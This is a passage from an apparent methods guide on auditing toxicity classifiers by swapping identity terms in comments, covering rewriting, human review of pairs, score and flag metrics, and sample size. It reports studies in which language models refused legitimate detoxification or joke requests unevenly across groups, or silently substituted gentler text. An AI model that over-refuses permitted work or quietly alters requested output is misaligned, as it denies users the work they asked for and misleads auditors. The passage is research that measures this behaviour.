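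LaMDA was compared with three other methods on 200 comments about Islam. Deletion removed words such as "Muslim" and "mosque", and substitution replaced them with Christian equivalents. The third method, Polyjuice, is a smaller language model trained to produce varied edits of a sentence. The last column below gives the average change in Perspective's score from the original to the new text, counting only usable pairs.

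| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Usable pairs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | Too few pairs |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |

Deletion often left broken sentences, and Polyjuice usually failed to remove the reference to Islam. Simple substitution gave more usable pairs than LaMDA for comments about Islam, but the two methods did about equally well on comments about Judaism, LGBQ+ people and transgender people. Only about 35% of the pairs for transgender people were usable with either method. One difficulty is that people write "transgender athletes" but call other athletes just "athletes", so a comment about "cisgender athletes" still suggests a debate about transgender people.

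LaMDA might have done better with a different way of selecting rewrites. Across all four topics, 200 of its top-ranked rewrites failed the human check, but for 105 of those comments one of the researchers found a plausible rewrite further down the list. Including these rewrites would have raised the overall success rate to 75%. An auditor who repeats this method should show the raters several candidates for each seed.

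Fryer and colleagues suggest that substitution changed Perspective's score least because the new texts were still about religion. If Perspective scores any mention of religion higher, replacing Islam with Christianity will not reveal that bias. The other topics fit this explanation, as substitution lowered the score by only 0.04 for comments about Judaism but by 0.28 for comments about LGBQ+ people. However, each average comes from just ten usable pairs.

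The larger changes from deletion and LaMDA do not necessarily mean that those methods measure bias better. Deletion compares a comment about Muslims with one that names no religion, while substitution compares it with one about Christians. A newspaper may want both comparisons. The averages also come from different sets of comments, because each method failed on different ones. Only 39.3% of LaMDA's rewrites were usable under a stricter standard that required a score of at least 3 for meaning. Its other usable pairs contained looser edits, which could have changed the toxicity score for reasons unrelated to Islam.

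Details from the examples in the prompt can also appear in the rewrites. One set of seven examples was about transgender people, and the last two concerned beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand. With this set, the rewrites of 100 comments contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand, compared with none when the prompt used the unrelated examples.

### Faults of newer generating models

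Newer models write more fluently than LaMDA, but researchers who check the models' probes still find many faults. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to write paired probes for sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. The user names a type of bias and some groups. The model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences about those stereotypes, makes a version of each sentence for each of the other groups, and then varies the wording and grammar.

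Automatic checks removed 17.61% of these probes, mostly because the rewrite had failed to change the group. An earlier system, BiasTestGPT, had lost 37.9%. Two of the researchers then read the probes that had passed the automatic checks and removed another 635.

Some of the faults were misreadings, as when a model asked for sentences about "straight" people wrote about a strict teacher. Others were inventions, such as changing a Sunday school teacher into a Muslim "Friday school teacher", or stereotypes, such as having young athletes train for a basketball tournament if they were Christian but a kabaddi tournament if they were Muslim. A classifier that scored the basketball and kabaddi sentences differently might be responding to the sport.

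Giving the model a list of terms does not solve this. Bauer and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite Dutch posts with and without their list of 85 terms. With the list, the model applied the terms too literally, producing "coming out as old" and changing an idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into a meaningless phrase about making someone white. Without the list, the results were more realistic, but the model sometimes changed too much, and once replaced a football club's colours with terms for levels of education.

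None of this work gives a current figure comparable to LaMDA's 62.3%. Kardkovács and colleagues had their models write new sentences, which is easier than editing a stranger's comment, and Bauer and colleagues described faults without counting them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes a sensible routine for altering call transcripts. When a variant fails a check on its meaning, the program makes up to three new attempts before dropping it. An auditor who uses a current model should read a random sample of at least 100 of its pairs and report how many were usable.

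Refusals cause a different problem, because models refuse posts about some groups more often than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful posts while keeping their meaning. Depending on the model and dataset, between 3% and 32% of the answers were refusals or came with unwanted moral advice. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the original data, while posts about gender were 0.81 times as common. The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts. An auditor who dropped the refusals would probably keep fewer and milder posts about nationality than about gender.

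The model may also replace the requested text with a gentler one. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes by a member of one group about another, and then reversed the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate differed by 67.5 percentage points between wealthy people joking about poor people and the reverse, while Grok 4's differed by 3.8 points. GPT-4o refused outright 62.7% of requests for a White person's joke about a Black person. With the roles reversed, it refused 25.0% outright and offered a substitute joke for 47.5%.

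For an audit, such substitutes are worse than refusals because they are easier to overlook. Suppose a model writes a harsh insult about French people and a mild one about deaf people. If the classifier flags only the harsh one, it may have judged both correctly, but the auditor will conclude that it misses abuse of deaf people. Models may also write probes that are more positive than real comments. Between 78% and 93% of the first sentences that Kardkovács and colleagues generated were positive, so they had to ask for negative versions too.

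The simplest protection is to hide the group from the model. The auditor asks for a sentence about "[GROUP]", or replaces the identity term in a comment with that placeholder before asking for a rewrite. A script then fills in each group's name, so any softening affects all the versions equally. This doesn't work when the rewrite has to change details connected to the group, such as "captions". The auditor then has to tell the model which group it is and check for refusals afterwards. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a second language model for this check when it had models edit people's posts. It ran the check twice on each answer and removed any answer that was marked as a refusal at least once. An auditor who discards one version of a seed should discard the others too, so that all groups keep the same seeds.

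### Choosing seeds without labels

Fryer and colleagues used only seeds that at most 10% of human annotators had called toxic. Some comments are toxic only because of a slur, and the rewriting would remove it and so change the correct label. Garg and colleagues also concentrated on non-toxic comments, because changing the group in an attack is more likely to change the correct label. An auditor without labels cannot select seeds this way, and cannot assume that most comments about a group are harmless. In the Dutch hate speech data, about half of the posts containing a group term were labelled "offensive" or "violent".

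Harmless templates avoid the problem, since the auditor writes them. For real comments, the best substitute is to have a person screen them quickly, keeping those that are clearly harmless and dropping any that are doubtful. At ten seconds each, 600 comments take 100 minutes. It is better to hide the group's name during the screen, so that the reader's associations with the group do not affect the choice. The remaining seeds will be easier to classify than average, which probably makes the classifier look better than it is.

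Choosing seeds that the classifier itself scores low can hide the bias the auditor is looking for, even though it would save those 100 minutes. Suppose 100 harmless comments mention deafness. The classifier scores 60 of them at 0.05 whether the word is "deaf" or "French", and the other 40 at 0.75 with "deaf" and 0.05 with "French". At a threshold of 0.7, 40 of the 100 pairs flip. An auditor who keeps only comments with an original score below 0.1 will discard those 40 and find no flips among the remaining 60.

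Choosing comments by score can also create a gap where there is no bias. A very low score is often partly due to chance, so if the auditor selects comments because their "French" version scored low, the "deaf" version of the same comments will tend to score higher, even if the classifier treats the two groups alike on average. Choosing seeds with a second classifier carries the same risk if the two classifiers share false associations.

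If there is no time for people to screen the comments, the auditor can use a random sample, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did. Flips will still reveal errors, but not whether they are false positives or false negatives.

### A recipe for the first set of probes

The numbers below are a reasonable start for a newspaper or a medium-sized forum. The number of seeds matters more than the number of probes, because 28 versions of one comment give much less evidence than 28 different comments.

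1. **Choose the groups.** Include groups that are common among the site's users and groups that its users argue about. Bauer and colleagues added Moroccans to their Dutch list and left out Sikhs, because a translated American list would not have suited the Netherlands. Six groups are manageable.
2. **Choose the terms.** Give each group about four, including the words its members use for themselves and those that other users use for them. Add about four comparison terms, such as the majority group's name and an ordinary adjective. This makes 28 terms. Keep a version of each text with no group term as well.
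3. **Write 30 templates,** 20 of them harmless and 10 toxic, and fill each with all 28 terms. This gives 840 probes. Correct the grammar by hand.
4. **Find 200 real comments** of at most 50 words in which the terms fit. Draw them at random, have someone screen them for toxicity, and put every term into every comment, which gives 5,600 probes.
5. **Use rewriting for one or two groups** where a word swap would leave obvious clues behind. At LaMDA's success rate for comments about Islam, 100 usable pairs need about 170 seeds. At its rate for transgender people they need about 280. Have a person read every pair.
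6. **Keep the three kinds of probe apart** when calculating results. A gap that appears only in rewritten pairs may come from the rewriting.
7. **Record how each probe came about.** Save its exact text, its seed or template, the term and the group. For generated text, also save the model's name and version, the date, the full prompt and the settings. Count refusals and discarded probes separately for each group, and note the reason for each.

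## Checking that paired texts deserve the same score

The inference from a flip to an error has two premises:

1. The two texts deserve the same label.
2. The classifier flagged one of them and passed the other.

The scores show whether the classifier makes different decisions on two paired texts, but only human judgement can establish the same-label assumption, that both texts deserve the same decision. If one text is toxic and the other harmless, different decisions may both be correct, while identical decisions must include one mistake. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric. An auditor who leaves them in will count some correct decisions as bias and some mistakes as equal treatment.

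### Pairs that break the assumption

Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and hardly ever use "straight" as one, so a classifier that flags only the first sentence may be right. But swapping "gay" for "straight" in "Some people are gay" doesn't change how toxic the sentence is. An auditor therefore can't approve the pair "gay" and "straight" once and then use it in every sentence.

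A word list that pairs "black" with "white" will also turn "black power" into "white power", a white supremacist slogan. Names can cause the same problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, and the same is surely true of toxicity scores. They argue that trends across a varied set of sentences still reveal bias, even if some pairs deserve different scores. That is reasonable if such pairs are rare and shift the results in both directions. With social groups, the shifts probably won't cancel out, because slurs and stereotypes target some groups far more than others.

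Stereotypes are harder to judge. Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, discuss posts that call a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" removes the stereotype but leaves an insult, so a site that simply deletes toxic comments should delete both versions. However, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that assuming someone is a terrorist does more harm when the person is Muslim than when they are an atheist. They add that moderation mostly involves deciding how far to escalate a post and how much human oversight it needs. If a site reviews the highest-scoring comments first, a higher score for the version about Muslims could be appropriate. Treating a gap in scores as bias therefore requires a stronger assumption than treating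 a flip in the classifier's decision as an error.

A comment about "transgender athletes" and the same comment about "cisgender athletes" may well deserve the same label, but, as Fryer and colleagues pointed out, both allude to transgender people, because writers seldom name the majority group. A classifier that reacts to any discussion of transgender people will score both comments high, so the gap will look small. Comparing "transgender athletes" with plain "athletes" avoids this, which is one reason to keep a version of every probe with no group term.

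Whether a pair is asymmetric also depends on the site's rules. The definition of hate speech that comes with HateCheck lists sex and national origin but not immigration status. When *Same Sentence, Different Construct* added this definition to its prompt, Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. Read literally, the definition makes a pair about immigrants and Muslims asymmetric, although the same pair is fine under a rule against rudeness to anybody.

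### Why harmless texts are safer

Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs among non-toxic comments than among toxic ones. Their first reason is that some sentences are toxic only because of the group they name. Suppose a sentence insults one of seven groups, because of a stereotype, but is harmless about the other six. Five of the six possible swaps from a harmless version keep the label, while none of the swaps from the toxic version does. Their second reason is that stereotypes are more likely to appear in attacks on the stereotyped group than in harmless comments about another group.

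Garg and colleagues mention an exception to the rule: harmless comments about "black power". An auditor without labels can apply the rule only after checking by hand that the seed texts are harmless. An audit that uses only harmless texts also cannot detect abuse that the classifier misses.

Toxic templates can fill that gap if the words around the group's name are toxic by themselves, as in "I hate [group]". Probes are risky when the group's name is what makes them insulting. Of the 421 HateCheck templates with the same label for all seven groups, 325 are hateful.

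Davani and colleagues tried to remove asymmetric pairs automatically. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable each sentence was, and kept a swapped version only if

P(swapped sentence) ≥ P(original sentence)

Replacing "Muslim" with another group in a sentence about terrorism usually makes the sentence less probable, so the filter drops the pair. But probability measures how usual a sentence is, not how toxic it is. The filter would probably drop the pair if "I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke" became "I'm French and the captions here are a joke", because the new sentence is odd, even though both deserve the same label. It might well keep "Black power" and "White power", because both phrases are familiar, even though they deserve different labels.

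A newer option is to have a second language model check the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used GPT-4o to edit texts and Qwen3-32B to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Either method can help decide which pairs people should read first, but people should make the final decision, because the checking model may have learned the same associations as the classifier.

### What equal scores everywhere would cost

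Garg and colleagues also trained a model to ignore identity terms by penalising it whenever swapping a term changed its output. On short toxic comments, the average gap between the scores of paired texts fell from 0.241 for the ordinary model to 0.004. Among the toxic comments in their test set that named a group, the new model missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, and none of the 20 did.

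Equal scores were therefore the wrong goal for about a third of the lost comments. If a comment is toxic only because of the group it names, a model that ignores the name cannot detect the toxicity. The estimate of a third is rough because it rests on one person's judgement. Asymmetry does not explain the other 56 losses. The ordinary model may have caught some of those partly because it associated the group's name with abuse, an association that also makes it flag harmless comments.

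Requiring equal scores only for harmless comments during training did not solve the problem. Identity terms also had little effect on the model's scores for toxic comments, where the average gap between paired texts was just 0.029.

An auditor who ranks classifiers by their average gap on unreviewed pairs will tend to favour models like these. Many published tests have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, excluding hate speech detection, and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as ideal. A near-zero gap is desirable when both texts in a pair deserve the same label, but on asymmetric pairs it means that the classifier is missing abuse or flagging harmless texts.

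### Reviewing the pairs

Reviewers decide whether the two texts in each pair should get the same label. This is a narrower question than whether a text is toxic. Two people may disagree about whether "the captions here are a joke" is rude, yet agree that it is no ruder from a deaf person than from a French one. Fryer and colleagues told their raters to consider only whether a classifier would cause harm by treating the two texts differently. In their instructions, "I hate straight people" and "I hate white people" deserve the same label, but "Can't trust a Christian, they don't have morals" and the version about a velociraptor do not.

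The following procedure adapts theirs to an audit:

1. Find three reviewers who know the site's rules and did not write the probes. Include members of the groups that the probes name. Fryer and colleagues' three raters were all white citizens of Western countries, and they acknowledged that this could have influenced which substitutions seemed neutral to them.
2. Show the reviewers the site's definition of toxicity and the two texts in random order. Hide the scores, because a reviewer who knows that a pair flipped may look for a reason to excuse the classifier.
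3. Offer four answers: "same label", "different labels", "unsure" and "makes no sense". A reviewer who chooses "different labels" should say which text is toxic and why.
4. Try the instructions on 50 pairs, discuss the disagreements and clarify the wording. Fryer and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 50 to 100 examples.
5. Have two reviewers judge each pair independently, and ask the third to decide when they differ. If there is still no majority, or the majority is unsure, mark the pair as doubtful.

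Fryer and colleagues treated a majority of "unsure" as a "no" and discarded three-way splits. Keeping doubtful pairs in their own category is better, because readers can then see how much the audit's result depends on them. The individual answers are also worth keeping, because a majority can outvote the only reviewer from the group concerned.

Having reviewers write down their reasons for rejecting a pair guards against those who share the classifier's bias. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A reviewer who thinks the same way would reject these pairs as asymmetric, and the audit would lose a real finding. A good reason for rejecting a pair identifies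 something specific in the sentence, such as a slur, a slogan or a stereotype.

Reviewers can read every pair if there are only 100. The set recommended in the previous section is much larger, with 28 terms in each of 230 templates and comments. For that set, reviewers can read each template or comment once, with a gap where the term goes, and cross out any terms that would change the label. At a minute each, this takes each reviewer just under four hours.

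If the seeds are harmless, reviewers should reject few pairs on these grounds. Fryer and colleagues used harmless seeds, and in their comparison on Islam they judged that 96% of LaMDA's rewrites and all of the word substitutions deserved the same label as the original.

### Counting the valid pairs

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs flip. The reviewers reject 8 of the flipped pairs and 12 of the others because the two texts deserve different labels:

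| | Flipped | Did not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Different labels | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All pairs | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 80 valid pairs, 12 flipped, so the flip rate is 15%, compared with 20% before the review. If the reviewers had checked only the flipped pairs, they would have removed 8 pairs instead of 20, and the auditor would have reported a flip rate of 12 out of 92, or 13%.

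With a larger set, the reviewers can check a mix of every flipped pair and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs flip, and the reviewers reject 30 of those and 10 of a sample of 100 from the other 900. That leaves 70 valid flips and an estimated 810 valid pairs that did not flip, so the flip rate among valid pairs is about 70/880, or 8%.

The rejected pairs can still reveal classifier errors. In the first example, the classifier made the same decision about both texts in 12 asymmetric pairs, so it made exactly one error in each pair. Together with the 12 valid flips, that makes at least 24 errors in 200 texts, or 12%. This only works for pairs that the reviewers rejected because the two texts deserve different labels, so pairs that make no sense need a separate count.

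The auditor should also calculate the flip rate without the doubtful pairs. If 10 of the 80 pairs counted as valid are doubtful, and 4 of those 10 flipped, the rate without them is 8/70, or 11.4%. The auditor should report all three rates: 20% for all pairs, 15% for valid pairs, and 11.4% without the doubtful ones. If the choice between two classifiers changes with the rate used, the auditor should print the disputed sentences, because the choice depends on those few sentences.

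Reviewing the pairs is human annotation, although there isn't much of it. Two reviewers reading 100 pairs make 200 judgements, plus any tiebreaks, and the auditor can reuse these judgements for every classifier under the same rules. But the reviewed pairs are still a few labels of an unusual kind, so it would be misleading to present the audit as free of human judgement.

### Can anyone change only the identity?

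Social scientists have long used a similar method, the audit study, to study discrimination. Researchers might send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and many people say that any difference in the replies shows the effect of race alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. On this view, race is a social category built up through slavery, segregation and other institutions, and it affects what other facts about a person mean. For example, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's CV than on a white applicant's because of segregated and neglected schools.

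Kohler-Hausmann still regards audit studies as valuable evidence. They can reveal discrimination because most people agree that the applicants ought to be treated alike. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts, the skirts have different social meanings. Whether rejecting the man counts as discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may fairly expect. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies the objection to software, arguing that one has to say what race is and exactly what one is changing before asking what would have happened if someone had been of another race.

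Garg and colleagues reply that they change only the identity terms in a text, not people's identities. This answers part of the objection well. Replacing "deaf" with "French" is a precise operation that anyone can repeat, and if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, any change in the score must come from the swap.

But if the swap measures the effect of a word, as in this reply, that effect is not always unfair, as "That's so gay" shows. Somebody still has to judge whether the two texts should be treated alike, which is Kohler-Hausmann's point about the job applicants. The swap also can't support a direct conclusion about people, because deaf users' comments differ from French users' in more than one word.

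Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, examine a similar reply, that audit studies change only the decision-maker's perception of race. They cite experiments in which names typical of Black Americans also triggered beliefs about income and criminal records, so even a small signal can carry much more than race. They ask researchers to state what they take race to be and what fair treatment requires in light of it, but they don't conclude that testing is futile. An auditor can likewise record why each kind of pair deserves the same score, such as "The site's rules forbid rudeness, and saying that one is deaf does not make a complaint about captions any ruder."

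## Measuring the differences: scores, thresholds and sample size

After the review, the auditor sends both texts of each valid pair to the classifier and compares the scores. Suppose five comments mention a French person, and the auditor replaces "French" with "deaf" in each:

| Seed | Score with "French" | Score with "deaf" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | +0.18 |
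| 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.71 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.354 | 0.492 | +0.138 |

All five scores rose, but a site acts on flags, and the number of flags depends on the threshold. An auditor therefore needs measures of scores and at least one measure of flags. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined four measures that many later audits use, and Garg and colleagues defined a fifth.

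### Measures of the change in scores

In the formulas below, f(x) is the score of the seed text x, and f(xₙ) is its score after the auditor has put the term n into it. *ScoreSens* is the average signed change for one term:

ScoreSens(n) = mean over seeds of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

In the example, ScoreSens is 0.69/5, or 0.138. A positive value means the term raises scores on average. Increases and decreases cancel out, so ScoreSens can be close to zero even if the swap changes many scores a lot.

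The *counterfactual token fairness gap* (CTF gap) is the average absolute change, so nothing cancels:

CTF gap = mean over seeds of [mean over variants x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|]

ScoreSens is also 0.138 here, because every change went the same way. Suppose instead that the versions with "deaf" had scored 0.06, 0.40, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.58. Each score would have moved as far as before, so the CTF gap would still be 0.138. But three of the five scores would have fallen, and ScoreSens would be only 0.014. An auditor needs both numbers to describe the result, because ScoreSens alone would lead them to conclude that "deaf" hardly affects the classifier's scores, and the gap alone doesn't show which group the classifier scores higher.

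The sign of a score difference depends on which group's score is subtracted, so readers need to check this in each audit. In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues subtracted the marginalised group's score from the dominant group's, so a negative number means a higher score for the marginalised group. Averaging over terms can also hide a large difference for one of them. In the same audit, the mean difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+" label.

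*ScoreDev* and *ScoreRange* summarise many terms at once. For each seed, the auditor takes the scores of all its versions and calculates their standard deviation, or the difference between the highest and the lowest, and then averages over the seeds:

ScoreDev = mean over seeds of [standard deviation over terms of f(xₙ)]
ScoreRange = mean over seeds of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

With only two versions of each text, ScoreRange and ScoreDev add nothing to the CTF gap, because ScoreRange equals it (0.138) and ScoreDev is half of it. They become useful when there are more than two versions. For example, the toxicity model that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, but 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. The range is 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.08.

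Neither measure shows which group gets the higher scores. ScoreRange also depends on the number of terms in the list, because adding a term can widen the range but never narrow it. An audit with 28 terms will usually produce a larger ScoreRange than an audit with six, even on the same classifier and seeds. ScoreDev is safer for comparing audits with lists of different lengths.

These measures are all averages, which can hide a few extreme pairs. Garg and colleagues' strict definition of counterfactual fairness requires the scores in every pair to differ by no more than a chosen limit, such as 0.1. In the example, three of the five pairs exceed that limit. A list of the ten pairs with the largest changes takes up half a page and often explains a result better than any average.

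### Flags, and why small sets mislead

*LabelDist* compares the texts that the classifier flags before and after the swap. If A is the set of seeds that it flags in their original version and B the set that it flags with the new term, then

LabelDist = 1 − (number of seeds in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

This is the Jaccard distance between the two sets. It is 0 if the classifier flags the same seeds both times and 1 if the two sets have no seed in common. With several terms, the auditor averages over them. The five seeds give very different results at different thresholds:

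| Threshold | Seeds flagged with "French" | Seeds flagged with "deaf" | Flips | LabelDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | none | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0 | undefined |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the number of flips from two to one, yet LabelDist rises from 0.67 to its maximum. LabelDist ignores seeds that the classifier never flags, so when it flags very few texts, a single flip can produce a high value. At 0.8, LabelDist is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

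The same thing happens with larger samples. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 comments in each version, including 40 that it flags in both. Twenty pairs flip, which is 2% of all pairs, but LabelDist is 20/60, or 0.33. The flip rate is a better measure of how many users a swap would affect, while LabelDist is a better measure of how far the list of flagged comments depends on the term. LabelDist also doesn't distinguish new flags from lost ones, so the auditor should report how many seeds the classifier flagged only with "deaf", only with "French", and in both versions.

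This problem probably explains a strange result from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. On the original version of Toxic-BERT, the clinical disability terms raised the average score by only 0.01 but produced a LabelDist of 0.93. Most of their sentences are mild, like the one about the butterfly garden, so the model may have flagged only a few. A reader who saw just the 0.93 would think the terms had greatly changed the model's decisions.

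If the site won't disclose its threshold, it's best to report the number of flips at several thresholds, such as every 0.1 from 0.3 to 0.9. Picking the threshold with the most flips after seeing the scores would exaggerate the bias.

### Early results, and why high scores move less

When Prabhakaran and colleagues swapped controversial people's names into comments in 2019, ScoreRange for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.12 for all four sources. ScoreDev was only about 0.02, because most names gave similar scores and a few gave extreme ones. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by more than 0.03, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to get higher scores than musicians and athletes.

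LabelDist ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. The researchers took this to mean that roughly 10 to 40% of the sentences labelled toxic could flip. Strictly, it is a percentage of the sentences that the model flagged in at least one of the two versions. These figures come from testing one old model with a list of celebrities, so they are not a benchmark for current classifiers.

A more important finding for designing an audit is that the higher a comment's original score, the less a new name tended to change it. The correlation between the original score and the average size of the changes was −0.48. The other words in an abusive comment already give the model plenty of evidence, but the name may be the strongest evidence in a mild one.

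The way classifiers calculate scores adds to this. Most compute a number of any size, called a logit, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

If a word adds 1 to the logit, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73, but a score of 0.90 becomes only 0.96, and a score of 0.02 becomes only 0.05. The same change in the logit therefore moves the score more in the middle of the scale than at either end. For this reason, a smaller gap between groups on toxic probes than on harmless ones is not, by itself, evidence that the classifier treats groups more equally on abusive text.

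Results on templates fit this explanation. Garg and colleagues' ordinary model had a CTF gap of 0.180 on harmless templates and 0.061 on toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues also found mostly larger differences on harmless texts than on hateful ones, and attributed this to the upper limit of the scale. But on real comments, Garg and colleagues found a larger gap for toxic comments (the 0.241 mentioned earlier) than for harmless ones (0.140). Perhaps the group's name had raised many of those toxic comments' scores. Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and one word probably matters less in a longer comment.

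Small score changes near the top of the scale can still flip a comment's label if the threshold is there. Prabhakaran and colleagues found high LabelDist even at high thresholds, which few comments exceed. Auditors should calculate every measure separately for harmless and toxic probes, and show the original scores next to the changes.

### How far would any edit move the score?

Many kinds of edits can change a classifier's score. Replacing "French" with "deaf" changes the length and rhythm of a sentence as well as the group it mentions, so some of the change in score may have nothing to do with deafness. This matters most for the absolute measures, because random increases and decreases cancel out in ScoreSens but add up in the CTF gap.

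Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Compared to What?* using 919 medical questions. When they changed the patient's gender, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it changed 14.1% of its answers. An auditor who saw only the first figure would probably have reported a serious gender bias.

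They recommend comparing each swap with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because bigger edits flip more answers. For one of the questions they asked a smaller model, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. For each text, the auditor subtracts the change caused by the paraphrase from the change caused by the swap, then tests whether the average difference is above zero.

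In a toxicity audit, swapping one comparison term for another is a baseline that takes even less work than paraphrasing. If replacing "French" with "deaf" gives a CTF gap of 0.138, and replacing "French" with "tall" gives 0.12, then most of the first gap reflects a general sensitivity to wording. If "tall" gives 0.02, the first gap is mostly about deafness or something that goes with it. Neither baseline is perfect. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the test too strict, so Yang and colleagues warn against reading a failed test as proof that the group has no effect.

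Their experiments also show that an auditor who counts only flips can miss a consistent shift in scores. They asked a model whether the people in short biographies were professors or nurses, then swapped the gender. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the answers than paraphrasing did, a statistically significant but trivial difference. Yet making a biography female consistently reduced the log-odds of "professor" (the logit in the formula above) by about half a unit. The model's probabilities were usually so close to 0 or 1 that a shift of this size didn't change the answer. A similar shift in toxicity scores might cause no flips at a threshold of 0.9 and many at 0.6.

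### How many pairs are enough

Five pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The changes in the example have a standard deviation of 0.091, which gives a standard error of 0.041 (0.091 divided by the square root of 5). The 95% confidence interval for the mean change runs from about 0.03 to 0.25, so the true effect of "deaf" on comments like these could be slight or very large.

Pairing has already reduced the standard error, though. If the same ten scores had come from five comments about French people and five unrelated comments about deaf people, the standard error would be 0.138, more than three times as large. Comments differ much more from each other than from their own variants, and the paired calculation removes the differences between comments. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the mathematics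 is the same for one classifier on two versions of a text.

To plan the number of pairs, the auditor chooses the smallest mean change worth detecting, δ, and estimates the standard deviation of the changes, s. The usual conventions are a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the power) of finding a difference of size δ. Then

number of independent pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

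With s = 0.15 and δ = 0.02, the required sample is (2.80 × 7.5)², or about 441 pairs. Halving δ to 0.01 would quadruple that number. A pilot with 50 seeds gives a usable estimate of s.

Those 441 pairs must be independent, and pairs from the same template are not. If "My [group] neighbour never stops complaining" reacts strongly to "deaf", it will probably react to "blind" too. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is 0 if changes within a template are no more alike than changes from different templates, and 1 if they are identical. With m pairs per template, the auditor has to multiply the number of pairs by the *design effect*:

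design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

For ten pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the audit needs about 1,630 pairs. That means 163 templates. Adding more pairs to each template soon stops helping:

| Pairs per template | Templates needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | 441 |
| 2 | 287 | 573 |
| 5 | 194 | 970 |
| 10 | 163 | 1,632 |
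| 20 | 148 | 2,955 |

Even with an unlimited number of pairs per template, the audit would need 132 templates. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) found the same pattern when planning field experiments on matched clusters. Beyond about 50 units per cluster, adding clusters increased the power more than adding units did. New clusters can also cost more than new units. Similarly, new templates take more work than new terms, because somebody has to write and review each template, while a script can add terms automatically. The best compromise is usually to use a few terms in each of many templates.

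The 200 comments recommended earlier are about enough. If each comment provides four pairs, one for each of a group's terms, the design effect is 1.9, and the 800 pairs are equivalent to about 421 independent ones. The audit could then detect a mean change of just over 0.02. The 20 harmless templates, with four pairs each, are equivalent to 42 independent pairs and could detect only a mean change of about 0.065 or more.

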